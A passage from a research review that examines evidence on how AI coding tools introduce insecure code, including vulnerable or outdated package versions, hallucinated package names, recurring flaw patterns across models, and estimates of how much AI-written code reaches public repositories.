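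The gap is smaller in studies of individual projects. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes a test on 12 popular Go projects in which a call-graph check reduced the number of reported vulnerabilities from 121 to 31. In *CAPE* (2026), researchers analysed 6,138 alerts from 30 projects and judged 43.3% of them unreachable. The average was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python projects. The researchers explain that npm projects install many build and test tools that the finished program never uses. The Maven figure shouldn't be applied to every kind of software, since more than half of the alerts in *CAPE* concerned code that the project could reach.

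Call graphs can miss calls that a program makes, and they can include paths that an attacker can't use. Python programs often choose which function to call while they are running, and a tool that only reads the code can miss such calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) points out that this makes "not reachable" a risky verdict, because developers may take it as a reason to stop looking. *SCARVA* (2026) gives an example of an unusable path in the database MongoDB, which includes a flawed compression library and contains code that can reach it, but never selects that library under its default settings. In tests on 30 Go cases for *VEX-Bench* (2026), tools that check reachability could not reliably tell affected projects from false alarms.

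Developers still have a good reason to update a package even if their code doesn't currently use its flawed function, because a feature they add later may call that function.

### What AI coding tools change

A model can make a program insecure by specifying an old version of a package, even if the code it writes has no flaws. This insecure pattern is unusual because a release with no known flaws when people wrote the training examples may have several by the time a model recommends it.

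Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number next to each package they used. Depending on the model, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known vulnerability. The figure was 46.2% for GPT-5.4 and 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most cases the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended, so a lack of recent information is not the main explanation. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them suitable versions from an outside source did.

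These percentages are too high to use as estimates for ordinary projects, because the researchers only included packages that had had at least one known vulnerability, and the models had to answer from memory. The results were lower, at 21.8% to 44.3%, when the researchers asked for a separate manifest, but those figures are harder to interpret. Models often left out the version, and the researchers then assumed the latest release. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 packages in this part of the test, yet 281 of its answers counted as vulnerable. At least 105 of those must have been due to flaws in the latest release, not to a version the model chose.

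Coding agents can look up a package's current version, and whether they do so makes a large difference. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two current systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any package. When the agents added the expected package, Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

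Neither agent chose an outdated version in any npm or PyPI run, where they mostly used package manager commands that find the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, has no such command, and both agents wrote an old version from memory every time. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the rates of outdated versions fall to about 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek. On Maven, Opus 5.5 usually checked the registry first and chose an outdated version in 6 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek checked less often and chose one in 19.

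An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose an older release on purpose to keep packages compatible. Mistaken choices were easy to correct. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that checks each version against the registry before the agent can save it, and makes the agent try again if the version is out of date. With this tool, Opus 5.5 ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

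*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in 2,807 popular repositories. Of the package versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. For 87% of the agents' vulnerable versions, a repaired version existed. The agents' changes introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while the people's changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

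The difference in fixes is more striking than the difference in new flaws, but it may reflect the tasks people gave the agents. The researchers couldn't match the tasks, and a developer updating old packages will fix more flaws than an agent asked to add a button. The study came out in January 2026, so its agents are older than the ones Sharma and colleagues tested. Its rates are far below those of Wang and colleagues partly because it covers all kinds of packages, including the many with no known flaws.

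Agents also tend to keep the flawed versions they find. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested nine agent set-ups with manifests that asked for an old version of a Python package with a known vulnerability. Each set-up was tested three times on each of ten packages, and installed the flawed version in all 30 runs. In a minority of runs, the agent mentioned the vulnerability but had still installed the package. Following the manifest is reasonable, since developers often have a reason for asking for an exact version, but it means that an agent working on an old project won't necessarily make it safer.

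Models also sometimes name packages that don't exist. Installing one normally fails, but almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can therefore look for names that models tend to invent, upload malicious code under one and wait for somebody to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

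*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often 16 models named packages that did not exist, using 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the names against the live registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. The commercial models had improved little, if at all.

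All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker could target users of several companies' models with one package. Few attackers seem to have tried. Only about 1% of the invented names had become real packages within six months, although at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. The newest of the five models came out in March 2026, and none of them had tools to check its answers. A current agent that tries to install a package will get an error if the name is unused. If an attacker has already taken the name, the installation will succeed, and a check that only confirms that the package exists won't help.

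All of this evidence on versions and names concerns what AI tools write, which is the first step in the proposed loop. Their manifests could end up in training data and make later models more likely to repeat the same old versions, but none of these researchers trained a model to test this.

### Who can fix the flaw

When a model's code specifies a flawed version of a package, the package's maintainers can publish a fix. But no maintainer is responsible for every project that contains flawed code the model wrote itself, just as with a vulnerable clone. The AI company can correct the model so it stops writing the flaw, but that doesn't change code people have already published.

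| | Dependency | Clone | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a recorded link to the source?** | Yes, in manifests and lock files | Usually not, unless somebody left a note or made a fork | Sometimes a signature from the AI tool, but no link to the training examples |
| **Does one fix reach all users?** | It is available to all of them, but many install it months later or never | No, each copy needs its own fix | No, a corrected model only affects new code |
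| **How fast does the flaw spread?** | At the next installation where version ranges allow it, and otherwise when somebody updates | One copy at a time, often over years | As soon as people use the model for that kind of task |
| **Who can act?** | The package's maintainers first, then the maintainers and developers who depend on it | The owner of each copy, if they learn of the flaw | The AI company for future output, and each project's owner for existing code |

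## Why unrelated AI-written projects share the same flaws

Suppose two developers ask the same model for an item search, and both get the version that pastes the visitor's text into the database command. Their projects now have the same SQL injection flaw, although neither developer copied from the other and the projects share no packages. The model is a common source, meaning one origin that puts the same flaw into many unrelated projects.

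Fixing a flaw in one project before a second developer copies the code keeps the flaw out of the copy, but it doesn't help the second project if each developer had a model write the code. The two model-written versions can also have different variable names and layouts, so a search for matching text may not find both.

Models from different companies may also make the same mistake, because companies train them on much of the same public code. A sudden increase in one flaw across many new projects is therefore not evidence for the whole loop, since models emitting the flaw could be enough to explain it.

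### How often current models write insecure code

The longest-running series of tests comes from Veracode. Its 80 tasks include five for each combination of programming language and weakness. The weaknesses are SQL injection, poor encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which a visitor's text reaches a log file unfiltered and can create false entries. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), a press release from July, gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%. Models specialised in coding did no better than general ones. Models that reason step by step before answering averaged 56%, and the others 51%.

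In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The improvement since July is probably smaller than it appears. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models. Pass rates for individual weaknesses changed much less.

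| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The average of these four rates rose by about one point, not six. The best score has hardly risen either. Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier.

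The October rates in the table average 50%, well below the headline figure of 62%, and Vonk could not find an explanation. The spring results also have a gap, with 49% for the four weaknesses and 55% overall. Since every combination has the same number of tasks, the two averages should match if every answer counts equally. Veracode presumably weights the answers differently or includes different models in the two calculations, but either way the headline averages are rough.

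The separate rates are more useful for studying the loop because it concerns particular patterns. In the October figures, models wrote an SQL injection flaw in about 16% of the relevant answers and a cross-site scripting flaw in 82%. Veracode says this is because models can recognise a safe database query as a familiar pattern, but struggle to follow a visitor's text through several functions. Vonk adds that programmers can often prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a standard safe command, while log injection has no equally simple remedy. This may be why only the cross-site scripting rate improved.

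Veracode also blames old training data, especially for Java, where the October pass rate was 31%, compared with 57% to 64% for the other languages. It suggests that models learned from public Java code that predates modern security practice. It also argues that models write whatever they have seen most often, and that database queries with input pasted in far outnumber parameterised ones in older public code. Its own results don't fit this explanation well. If models simply repeated the most common version and that version was insecure, most of their answers would contain SQL injection flaws, and they don't. Either safe queries are more common in the training data than Veracode assumes, or another part of training steers models away from the flaw.

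Veracode has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the kind of scanner it uses to mark the answers, and a high failure rate helps to sell scanners. It recommends its products at the end of the July press release. The results may still be right, but they include only the flaws that Veracode's scanner detects.

A more serious problem is that people apply the averages to all AI-written code. Each of the 80 tasks has an insecure solution, whereas a lot of ordinary code, such as code that positions a button or adds up a bill, offers little opportunity for these flaws. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI "still ships a security hole in nearly half" of its code, but Veracode found that models failed 44% of tasks selected for their security risk.

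The figure is much lower for published files. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". After removing duplicates, text documents and unsuitable files, they kept 7,117 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The static analyser CodeQL found no weakness with a CWE entry in 87.9% of them. The other 861 files had 4,241 findings, an average of nearly five each. Among the files credited to ChatGPT, about 16% of the Python files had a finding, compared with 9% for JavaScript and 2.5% for TypeScript.

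The 87.9% doesn't show that the remaining AI-written code on GitHub is mostly secure. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than average, and CodeQL can miss flaws in a program's logic. On the other hand, some findings are fairly minor faults, such as failing to release a resource after using it. People may also have written some of the flawed code. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first security finding was 43 lines. They collected the files in February 2024, so the results apply to much older models than those Veracode tested.

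*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), a newer test that doesn't come from Veracode, turns each of 150 scenarios based on real vulnerabilities into three tasks: writing a function, a file or code for a whole repository. The researchers gave all 450 tasks to six leading coding agents, whose code usually worked but was rarely secure. Like Veracode's tasks, these focus on security risks, so the result supports Veracode's general finding but doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary code.

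Developers can affect how often models write insecure code by what they ask for. Sun and colleagues found that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved new web back ends (the parts of websites that run on servers). The instruction helped all three agents tested on this task, which used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Secure code already in the project also helped. Veracode gives no such instruction and tests models without the tools and existing code an agent would have, so its results are a better guide to what happens when nobody mentions security than to what current models can do.

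It is also unclear whether people would do better. Veracode gives no score for human programmers on its tasks, and Schreiber and Tippe had no comparison group. They cite two earlier studies of programmers using AI assistants. In one, people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, while in the other they wrote more secure code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repositories. This comparison is closer to everyday work, but the people and agents may not have had equally risky tasks.

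The feedback loop's effect on a pattern depends on whether models write it more or less often than it appears in existing code. Without a human baseline, we can't tell from even an 82% failure rate for cross-site scripting whether models are making that flaw more common.

### Flaws that recur across one model's projects

A model that fails half of its security tasks might make the same few mistakes repeatedly or a different mistake each time. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by having six models build 150 web applications each, including online shops, blogs and social networks. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all now have successors. For half of the tasks, the researchers worded the request five different ways to see whether the wording affected the flaws.

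They scanned the applications with CodeQL and Semgrep, then linked each finding to a feature a user would recognise, such as logging in or uploading a file. They defined a flaw as a combination of a feature and a scanner rule, so the same coding mistake in the login and upload features counts as two flaws. They used four measures of how often flaws recurred.

| Measure | What it means | Lowest model | Highest model |
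|---|---|---|---|
| Feature recurrence | Of the distinct flaws found in a feature, the share that occur in more than one application, averaged over features | Grok, 31.43% | Gemini 3 Pro, 51.23% |
| Rephrasing persistence | Of the distinct flaws found across five wordings of one request, the share that occur under more than one wording, averaged over requests | Grok, 11.96% | Composer, 35.53% |
| Domain recurrence | Of the distinct flaws found in one type of application, such as shops, the share that occur in more than one application of that type, averaged over types | Grok, 27.85% | Composer, 46.43% |
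| Cross-domain transfer | Of the distinct flaws found in one type of application, the share that also occur in at least one application of another type, averaged over types | GPT-5.2, 42.30% | Gemini 3 Pro, 58.67% |

The 51.23% for Gemini 3 Pro means that, for an average feature, about half of the different flaws found there turned up at least twice. It doesn't mean that half of the applications with a login page had the same flaw, because a flaw in two of 40 applications counts as much as a flaw in all 40. The score also tends to rise as researchers examine more applications, because each flaw has more chances to reappear. Applications built from different wordings count separately, so a flaw can count as recurring when it appears in two versions of the same shop.

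Some of the recurring flaws may also be one mistake counted several times. Kordonsky and colleagues list nine features for which Gemini 3 Pro had recurring flaws. For five of them, including logging out, the flaws flagged include leaving the web framework's debugging mode on. Debugging mode is a setting for the whole application, so this looks more like one general habit than five tied to particular features.

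Models repeated some mistakes when the wording changed, but most flaws depended on the wording or on chance. Even for Composer, a model from the coding tool Cursor, about 64% of the flaws appeared under only one of the five wordings. For Grok, it was 88%.

Kordonsky and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between types of application. Cross-domain transfer was higher than domain recurrence for every model, by about 17 points on average, and they conclude that many flaws come from a model's general coding habits. The gap is weak evidence for this because cross-domain transfer gives a flaw more chances to reappear. It covers all four remaining types of application, while domain recurrence covers only one.

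A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are five types of application, with 30 applications of each type, and a flaw has a 2% chance of occurring in any application. If the flaw occurs in one type, there is about a 27% chance that it occurs there more than once, and a 91% chance that it occurs somewhere among the 120 applications of other types. Cross-domain transfer would then be far higher than domain recurrence, even though the type of application made no difference. The transfer scores still show that many flaws were not confined to one type. For the average model, about half of the flaws found in one type also appeared in another.

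The best evidence that models have their own characteristic flaws comes from a prediction test. The researchers used one set of applications to list the flaws each model tended to produce, then checked the lists against new applications. For 72.5% of the new applications, the model's own list included at least one flaw found by Semgrep, a code scanner. Random lists of the same length did so for 20.3%. Using a different model's list reduced the share of findings covered by 16.4 percentage points.

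Using the wrong model's list reduced coverage by a factor of 1.36, to nearly three-quarters of what the right list covered. The models therefore differed but also had a lot in common.

All these results depend on how accurate the scanners were. In a manual check, the researchers judged 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine insecure patterns. A false alarm can recur as regularly as a real flaw, since the scanner applies the same rule each time. It would help to repeat the tests with working attacks and to report how many applications had each flaw, especially for newer models.

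### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three Python scripts that an office worker might want. The scripts collect product prices from a website, send emails to a list of people, and sort files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and merged duplicate findings, which left 17 types of flaw. Nine types appeared in code from all three chatbots, and 14 in code from at least two.

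The study is too small to show how often models share flaws in general. Kahn and Hastings made each request only once, and they used no static analyser or expert to check the review. They also told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script, and it reached that limit for all nine scripts, giving 45 findings. The review found between 12 and 14 types of flaw in each chatbot's code, but the limit would have made these totals similar even if one chatbot had written much worse code. The overlap in the types of flaw is therefore more informative than the totals.

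Similar training data could explain the overlap, but so could the requests. One request was for a script that visits whatever web address the user supplies, and several of the resulting scripts did not check that the address was safe. A human programmer might easily have left out the same check. To separate the effects of training and task, researchers would need human answers to the same requests, or answers from models trained on different data.

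Churilov found that five models invented 104 of the same package names. This overlap is harder to attribute to the task alone, because a request for code doesn't determine which non-existent package a model will name. The models may have learned similar naming conventions from similar training data. But inventing a package name is a different kind of mistake from writing an insecure query, and models could share one without the other.

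Software frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which applications are built, can also be a common source of flaws. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had each agent build the same web application three times in each of two repositories. They specified the features but left the security settings to the agents, then ran 33 tests that tried to exploit the results. They concluded that the headline scores "mostly tell a framework story", which suggests that the framework affected security more than the choice of agent did. If so, safer default settings in a framework could remove a flaw from the work of several models at once, much as newer database functions seem to have reduced SQL injection in popular PHP projects.

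Models can have similar failure rates but make different mistakes, so researchers have to compare particular patterns as well as totals. In the files that Schreiber and Tippe collected, about 9% of the JavaScript files credited to ChatGPT and about 9% of those credited to GitHub Copilot had findings. Calls to potentially dangerous functions made up 35% of Copilot's findings but were not among ChatGPT's five most common types. Only eight of the Copilot files had findings, so this difference may be due to chance.

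### Fifty different flaws or the same flaw fifty times

Suppose 1,000 projects each have an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, and every flaw is a different mistake. On average, 50 projects would be flawed. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 developers use the same model, which always makes the same mistake on one common task, and that 50 of the projects include this task. Again, 50 projects would be flawed, so a survey that only counted flaws would show no difference between the two groups.

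When 50 projects built with the same model share a flaw, anyone who discovers it in one project knows what is wrong with the other 49, which would not be the case if their mistakes were unrelated. An attacker can reuse the discovery, but a defender can also use it to write one scanner rule that finds every instance.

A shared flaw in existing code probably helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers only need some owners to leave it in place, while defenders have to persuade every owner to fix it. When Akhoundali and colleagues reported the copied file server flaw, only 14% of the notified projects fixed it. Defenders have the advantage with code not yet written, because one correction to the model can protect all its future users.

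A model usually makes a given mistake only some of the time. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 projects need a database query, and the model writes an SQL injection flaw in 16% of those, roughly the average rate in Veracode's October tests. About 48 projects then have the flaw. Somebody who knows about it can expect to find it in about one in six of the projects with a query, or one in 20 of all the projects. Discovering the flaw once is still valuable, but less so than if the model always made the mistake.

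A shared source also makes the total number of flaws less predictable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model always makes a certain mistake, and 1,000 projects use the model for the relevant task. The expected number of flawed projects is 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If each project instead had an independent 5% chance of containing the mistake, the number would almost always fall between 30 and 70.

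Most real cases would lie somewhere between these extremes. The spread depends on the correlation between projects, written ρ, which is 0 when their flaws are independent and 1 when either all of them have the flaw or none do. For N projects that each have a probability p of being flawed, and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the total is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically falls from 50. With 1,000 projects and a 5% flaw rate, it is about 7 when ρ is 0 and about 218 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 23. A weak tendency for projects to share mistakes can therefore make an unusually high total much more likely without changing the average.

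*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) makes a similar argument about attacks on AI models themselves. It argues that the danger comes from every model having the same weakness, and warns that different models can still share weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to the code they write. If developers divided their work among several models, fewer projects would share the flaws particular to one model, but this would do little about mistakes that all the models make. The benefit may be modest, since the wrong model's list covered nearly three-quarters as much as the right one in the tests by Kordonsky and colleagues.

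Shared flaws could also influence later models more than exact copies do. Like the varied copies of the Node.js file server, fifty answers from the same model may differ in names and layout, so they could all remain in a training set after a company removes duplicates.

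## How much AI-written code reaches public repositories and training data

A flaw that a model writes into fifty projects can influence a later model only if some of those projects end up in the later model's training data. Estimates of how much code AI writes don't settle whether that happens, because they often combine AI's share of the code people produce with its share of the code they publish and its share of the code an AI company keeps for training.

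These shares can differ widely. A developer might reject three of a model's answers and use the fourth in a company's private software, so none of the four becomes public. Another developer might publish AI-written code that an AI company later leaves out of its training corpus because the file looks too much like another one. Re-entry, the step in which AI-written code gets into a later model's training data, depends on the share in the corpus, which is the share outsiders know least about.

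### AI's share of the code people write

Most figures for how much code AI writes come from companies describing their own work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an early coding assistant that generated 8% of Meta's code. Developers accepted only 22% of its suggestions, so most of what it wrote never got into a project. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks the public output of coding agents, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic makes Claude and presumably uses it far more than a typical company does.

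Surveys usually measure how many people use AI rather than how much code it writes. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) cites a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92% of developers used AI coding tools. A developer who accepts one suggestion a week counts the same in that figure as one who hands whole projects to AI.

### Counting signatures in public code

Programmers save changes to a project in units called commits. When a coding agent makes a commit, it often adds a line naming itself as co-author or uses its own account. Researchers can count these signatures across millions of projects without having to judge from the code itself whether AI wrote it.

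The number of AI-written commits researchers find depends heavily on where they look. In data up to late 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's own account. When they also searched the commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests, but only 843 commits had its signature. Maintainers often combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which can erase the signature. Some tools never leave a signature, and developers can turn it off in others, so counts based on signatures are minimums.

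Horikawa, Li and colleagues' *Agent or Human?* (2026) counts commits signed by five agents in established GitHub projects, and AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) gives a count for all public commits. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) covers pull requests, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own figure for them.

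| Source | What the figure covers | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | Public commits signed by AI tools | One week in March 2026 | About 5% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Signed commits in 1,226 established projects | June 2025 to August 2026 | 6.0% |
| Amplifying | Signed pull requests in a sample of 1,990 recent public ones | November 2026 | 17.8% |
| Amplifying | Signed public pull requests in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
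| EconoTimes | GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft | September 2026 | Over 40% |

Rapid growth explains part of the difference between these estimates. GitHub's figure was only 17% in March 2026. In the six months before March, Claude Code's share of public commits rose from 0.7% to 4.5%, according to AI Focus. Shares of commits and pull requests can also differ because developers save many changes directly to their projects without opening a pull request.

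GitHub's 40% probably includes private projects. GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September, which implies a total of up to 275 million. Amplifying estimates that Claude Code signed 1.9 million public pull requests in one week of November, and that its signature was on about 17.5% of those created in a day. Amplifying's figures imply about 47 million public pull requests a month. Private repositories are the most likely reason for the gap between the two totals, and their code won't be in a corpus collected from public repositories.

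Amplifying's figures are rough too. Its commentary calls Google's agent Jules a "quiet riser", but its table lists nine pull requests by Jules in the latest week. It is also unclear why the share across 32 languages is so much higher than in the sample.

Studies of adoption produce larger numbers, but they count the projects that use AI rather than the amount of code it wrote. Robbes and colleagues estimated that developers had used coding agents in 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, up from 15% to 19% in October 2025 (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026). Even among projects with at least one AI-signed commit, Khosravani and Mockus attributed only 6.7% of commits to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December.

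In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, signed agents accounted for about 5.5% of all changed lines, close to their share of commits. The median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for the median human commit, so the share of commits could have understated the agents' share of changed lines. But a few enormous commits dominate the line totals for both agents and people.

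### Recognising AI-written code without a signature

A classifier can estimate how much AI-written code is public even when the code isn't labeled. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one on Python functions, the named blocks of code that make up programs. The human-written examples came mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed. For each example, one model described the function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. The classifier therefore had to learn how AI-written and human-written code differ when both do the same job.

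The researchers applied it to 31 million functions published on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from US developers by December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. Their estimate for US developers in 2020 was about zero, as expected, which makes the later figures more believable.

The estimate is far above the share of signed commits, even though it is older. The two figures are compatible because much of the AI-written code of 2024 came from chatbots and autocomplete tools that leave no signature. The estimate covers only Python functions that a developer had created or almost entirely rewritten. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may write in a different style. The data end before coding agents became common, so the share is probably higher now.

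Daniotti and colleagues corrected their estimate for the classifier's mistakes. A classifier misses some AI-written code and flags some human code by accident. Its recall is the share of AI-written code that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human code that it flags. If AI wrote a share *s* of all the code, the share flagged will be

observed = *s* × recall + (1 − *s*) × false positive rate.

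Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (observed − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 34% of functions, the corrected share of AI-written functions is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the flagged functions AI wrote.

Identifying individual pieces of code is much harder. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from agents' commits and tested whether detectors could still recognise them. The most precise detector on their full data found about half of the agents' commits, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Although it wrongly flagged only about 6% of human commits, these false alarms outnumbered the correct detections because there were 16 human commits for every one by an agent. Some of the "human" commits may have been unsigned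 AI work, so the detector's real precision could be somewhat better.

Most of the evidence that helped identify agent commits was in the commit message, because agents write longer messages than people do. Given the message and the code, the best detector scored a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the code alone, the figure fell to 72%. It fell to 53% when the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same projects.

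A corpus of source files usually doesn't include commit messages, so the best clue that code was written by AI may be gone by the time the code is in a training set. Detectors also go out of date. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the detectors' training data, one type of detector did barely better than chance at recognising its commits. A company couldn't rely on such a detector to remove all AI-written code from a corpus, and a researcher couldn't rely on it to compare models trained with and without that code.

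### What "AI Code in the Wild" can support

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to measure how much code is AI-written and how it affects security. (This is not the Wang team that tested models' choices of package versions.) They examined files that developers changed between 2022 and mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Their detector flagged 25% to 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language.

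The detector combines five existing tools for recognising AI-generated text. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human and AI-written files. It flagged 72.2% of the AI-written files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written (its precision). With 1,000 files of each kind, it would therefore flag 722 AI-written files and about 286 human ones, a false positive rate of about 28.6%.

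A detector with that error rate would flag more than a quarter of the files in a project with no AI-written code. Wang and colleagues report the flagged shares without correcting for this, and applying the formula changes the results considerably.

| Type of file | Flagged as AI-written | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |
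| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Main program logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| Tests | 22.3% | −15% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | −44% |

A negative share is impossible, so the 28.6% false positive rate can't be right for every type of file. For configuration files, for example, the rate can't be above 9.7%, because the detector flagged no more than 9.7% of them. If the rate is much lower than 28.6% for some types of file, it may be much higher for others.

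This makes even the 39% for TypeScript unreliable. The human test files came from 2008 to 2010, and TypeScript was first released in 2012, so the researchers could not have measured the detector's false positive rate on human TypeScript. If that rate were 20%, the corrected share would be 49%, and if it were 40%, the share would be 17%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low readings for C and Java to developers being cautious about using AI in critical software. They may be right, but a detector that makes different mistakes in different languages would produce the same pattern.

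The estimates over time are another reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year and GitHub Copilot was available only as a limited preview for the first half. Correcting for the detector's errors would raise the range to between 72% and 90%, which is even less plausible. These estimates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's file rates. For languages such as C++, Rust and Java, the share of files flagged fell to about 19% in early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

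The security findings depend on the same detector, which Wang and colleagues used to judge whether AI or a person wrote the code that introduced each of a large set of known vulnerabilities and the code that fixed it. In every language, they attribute less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI. Since the detector flags about 29% of human code as AI-written, it could have produced that result even if people had written every vulnerable line.

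The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI fixes more vulnerabilities than it adds. In the comparison by language, AI's share of the vulnerabilities introduced is higher than its share of the fixes in every language, by 0.4 percentage points for Rust and 7.6 for C#. In the comparison over time, AI's share of the fixes is higher for almost the whole period. The two comparisons might use different data or weights, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They also describe the result by language as "relatively positive" for security at the start of a paragraph and as negative at the end.

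Khosravani and Mockus used signatures, which are more reliable, to check who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This is evidence against AI-signed changes being unusually buggy, though people have had less time to find bugs in recent changes, and most bugs aren't security flaws.

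Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that "near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects", which would be direct evidence of a common source. But the body of the paper does not compare insecure code between projects. It shows that the detector flagged more code for some types of weakness than for others, with the highest rate, 50.7%, for CWE-1236. Two projects can have the same type of weakness without having similar code. SQL injection, for example, takes different forms. The tests by Kordonsky and colleagues, in which each model's list of typical flaws predicted flaws in its new applications, are much better evidence that models repeat the same flaws.

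### Published flaws with an AI signature

The Vibe Security Radar, which tracks AI-linked vulnerabilities, avoids most of these problems because it relies on signatures. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the team covers about 50 AI tools. When the commit that introduced a flaw has one of these tools' signatures, AI agents search the project's history to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

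The team found six such vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The amount of AI-signed code was also growing quickly, so this increase doesn't show that AI-written code was becoming less secure. Of the 78 cases the tracker listed by 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab rated 43 as critical or high severity.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. One reason is that the developers of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, rely heavily on AI-written code but have removed most of the signatures. The team could link only about 20 of OpenClaw's more than 300 security advisories to AI. The estimate is an informed guess based on projects like this rather than a random sample, and projects with so many advisories may be unusual. Claude Code appears most often in the tracker, but Zhao says this is mostly because it always leaves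 a signature.

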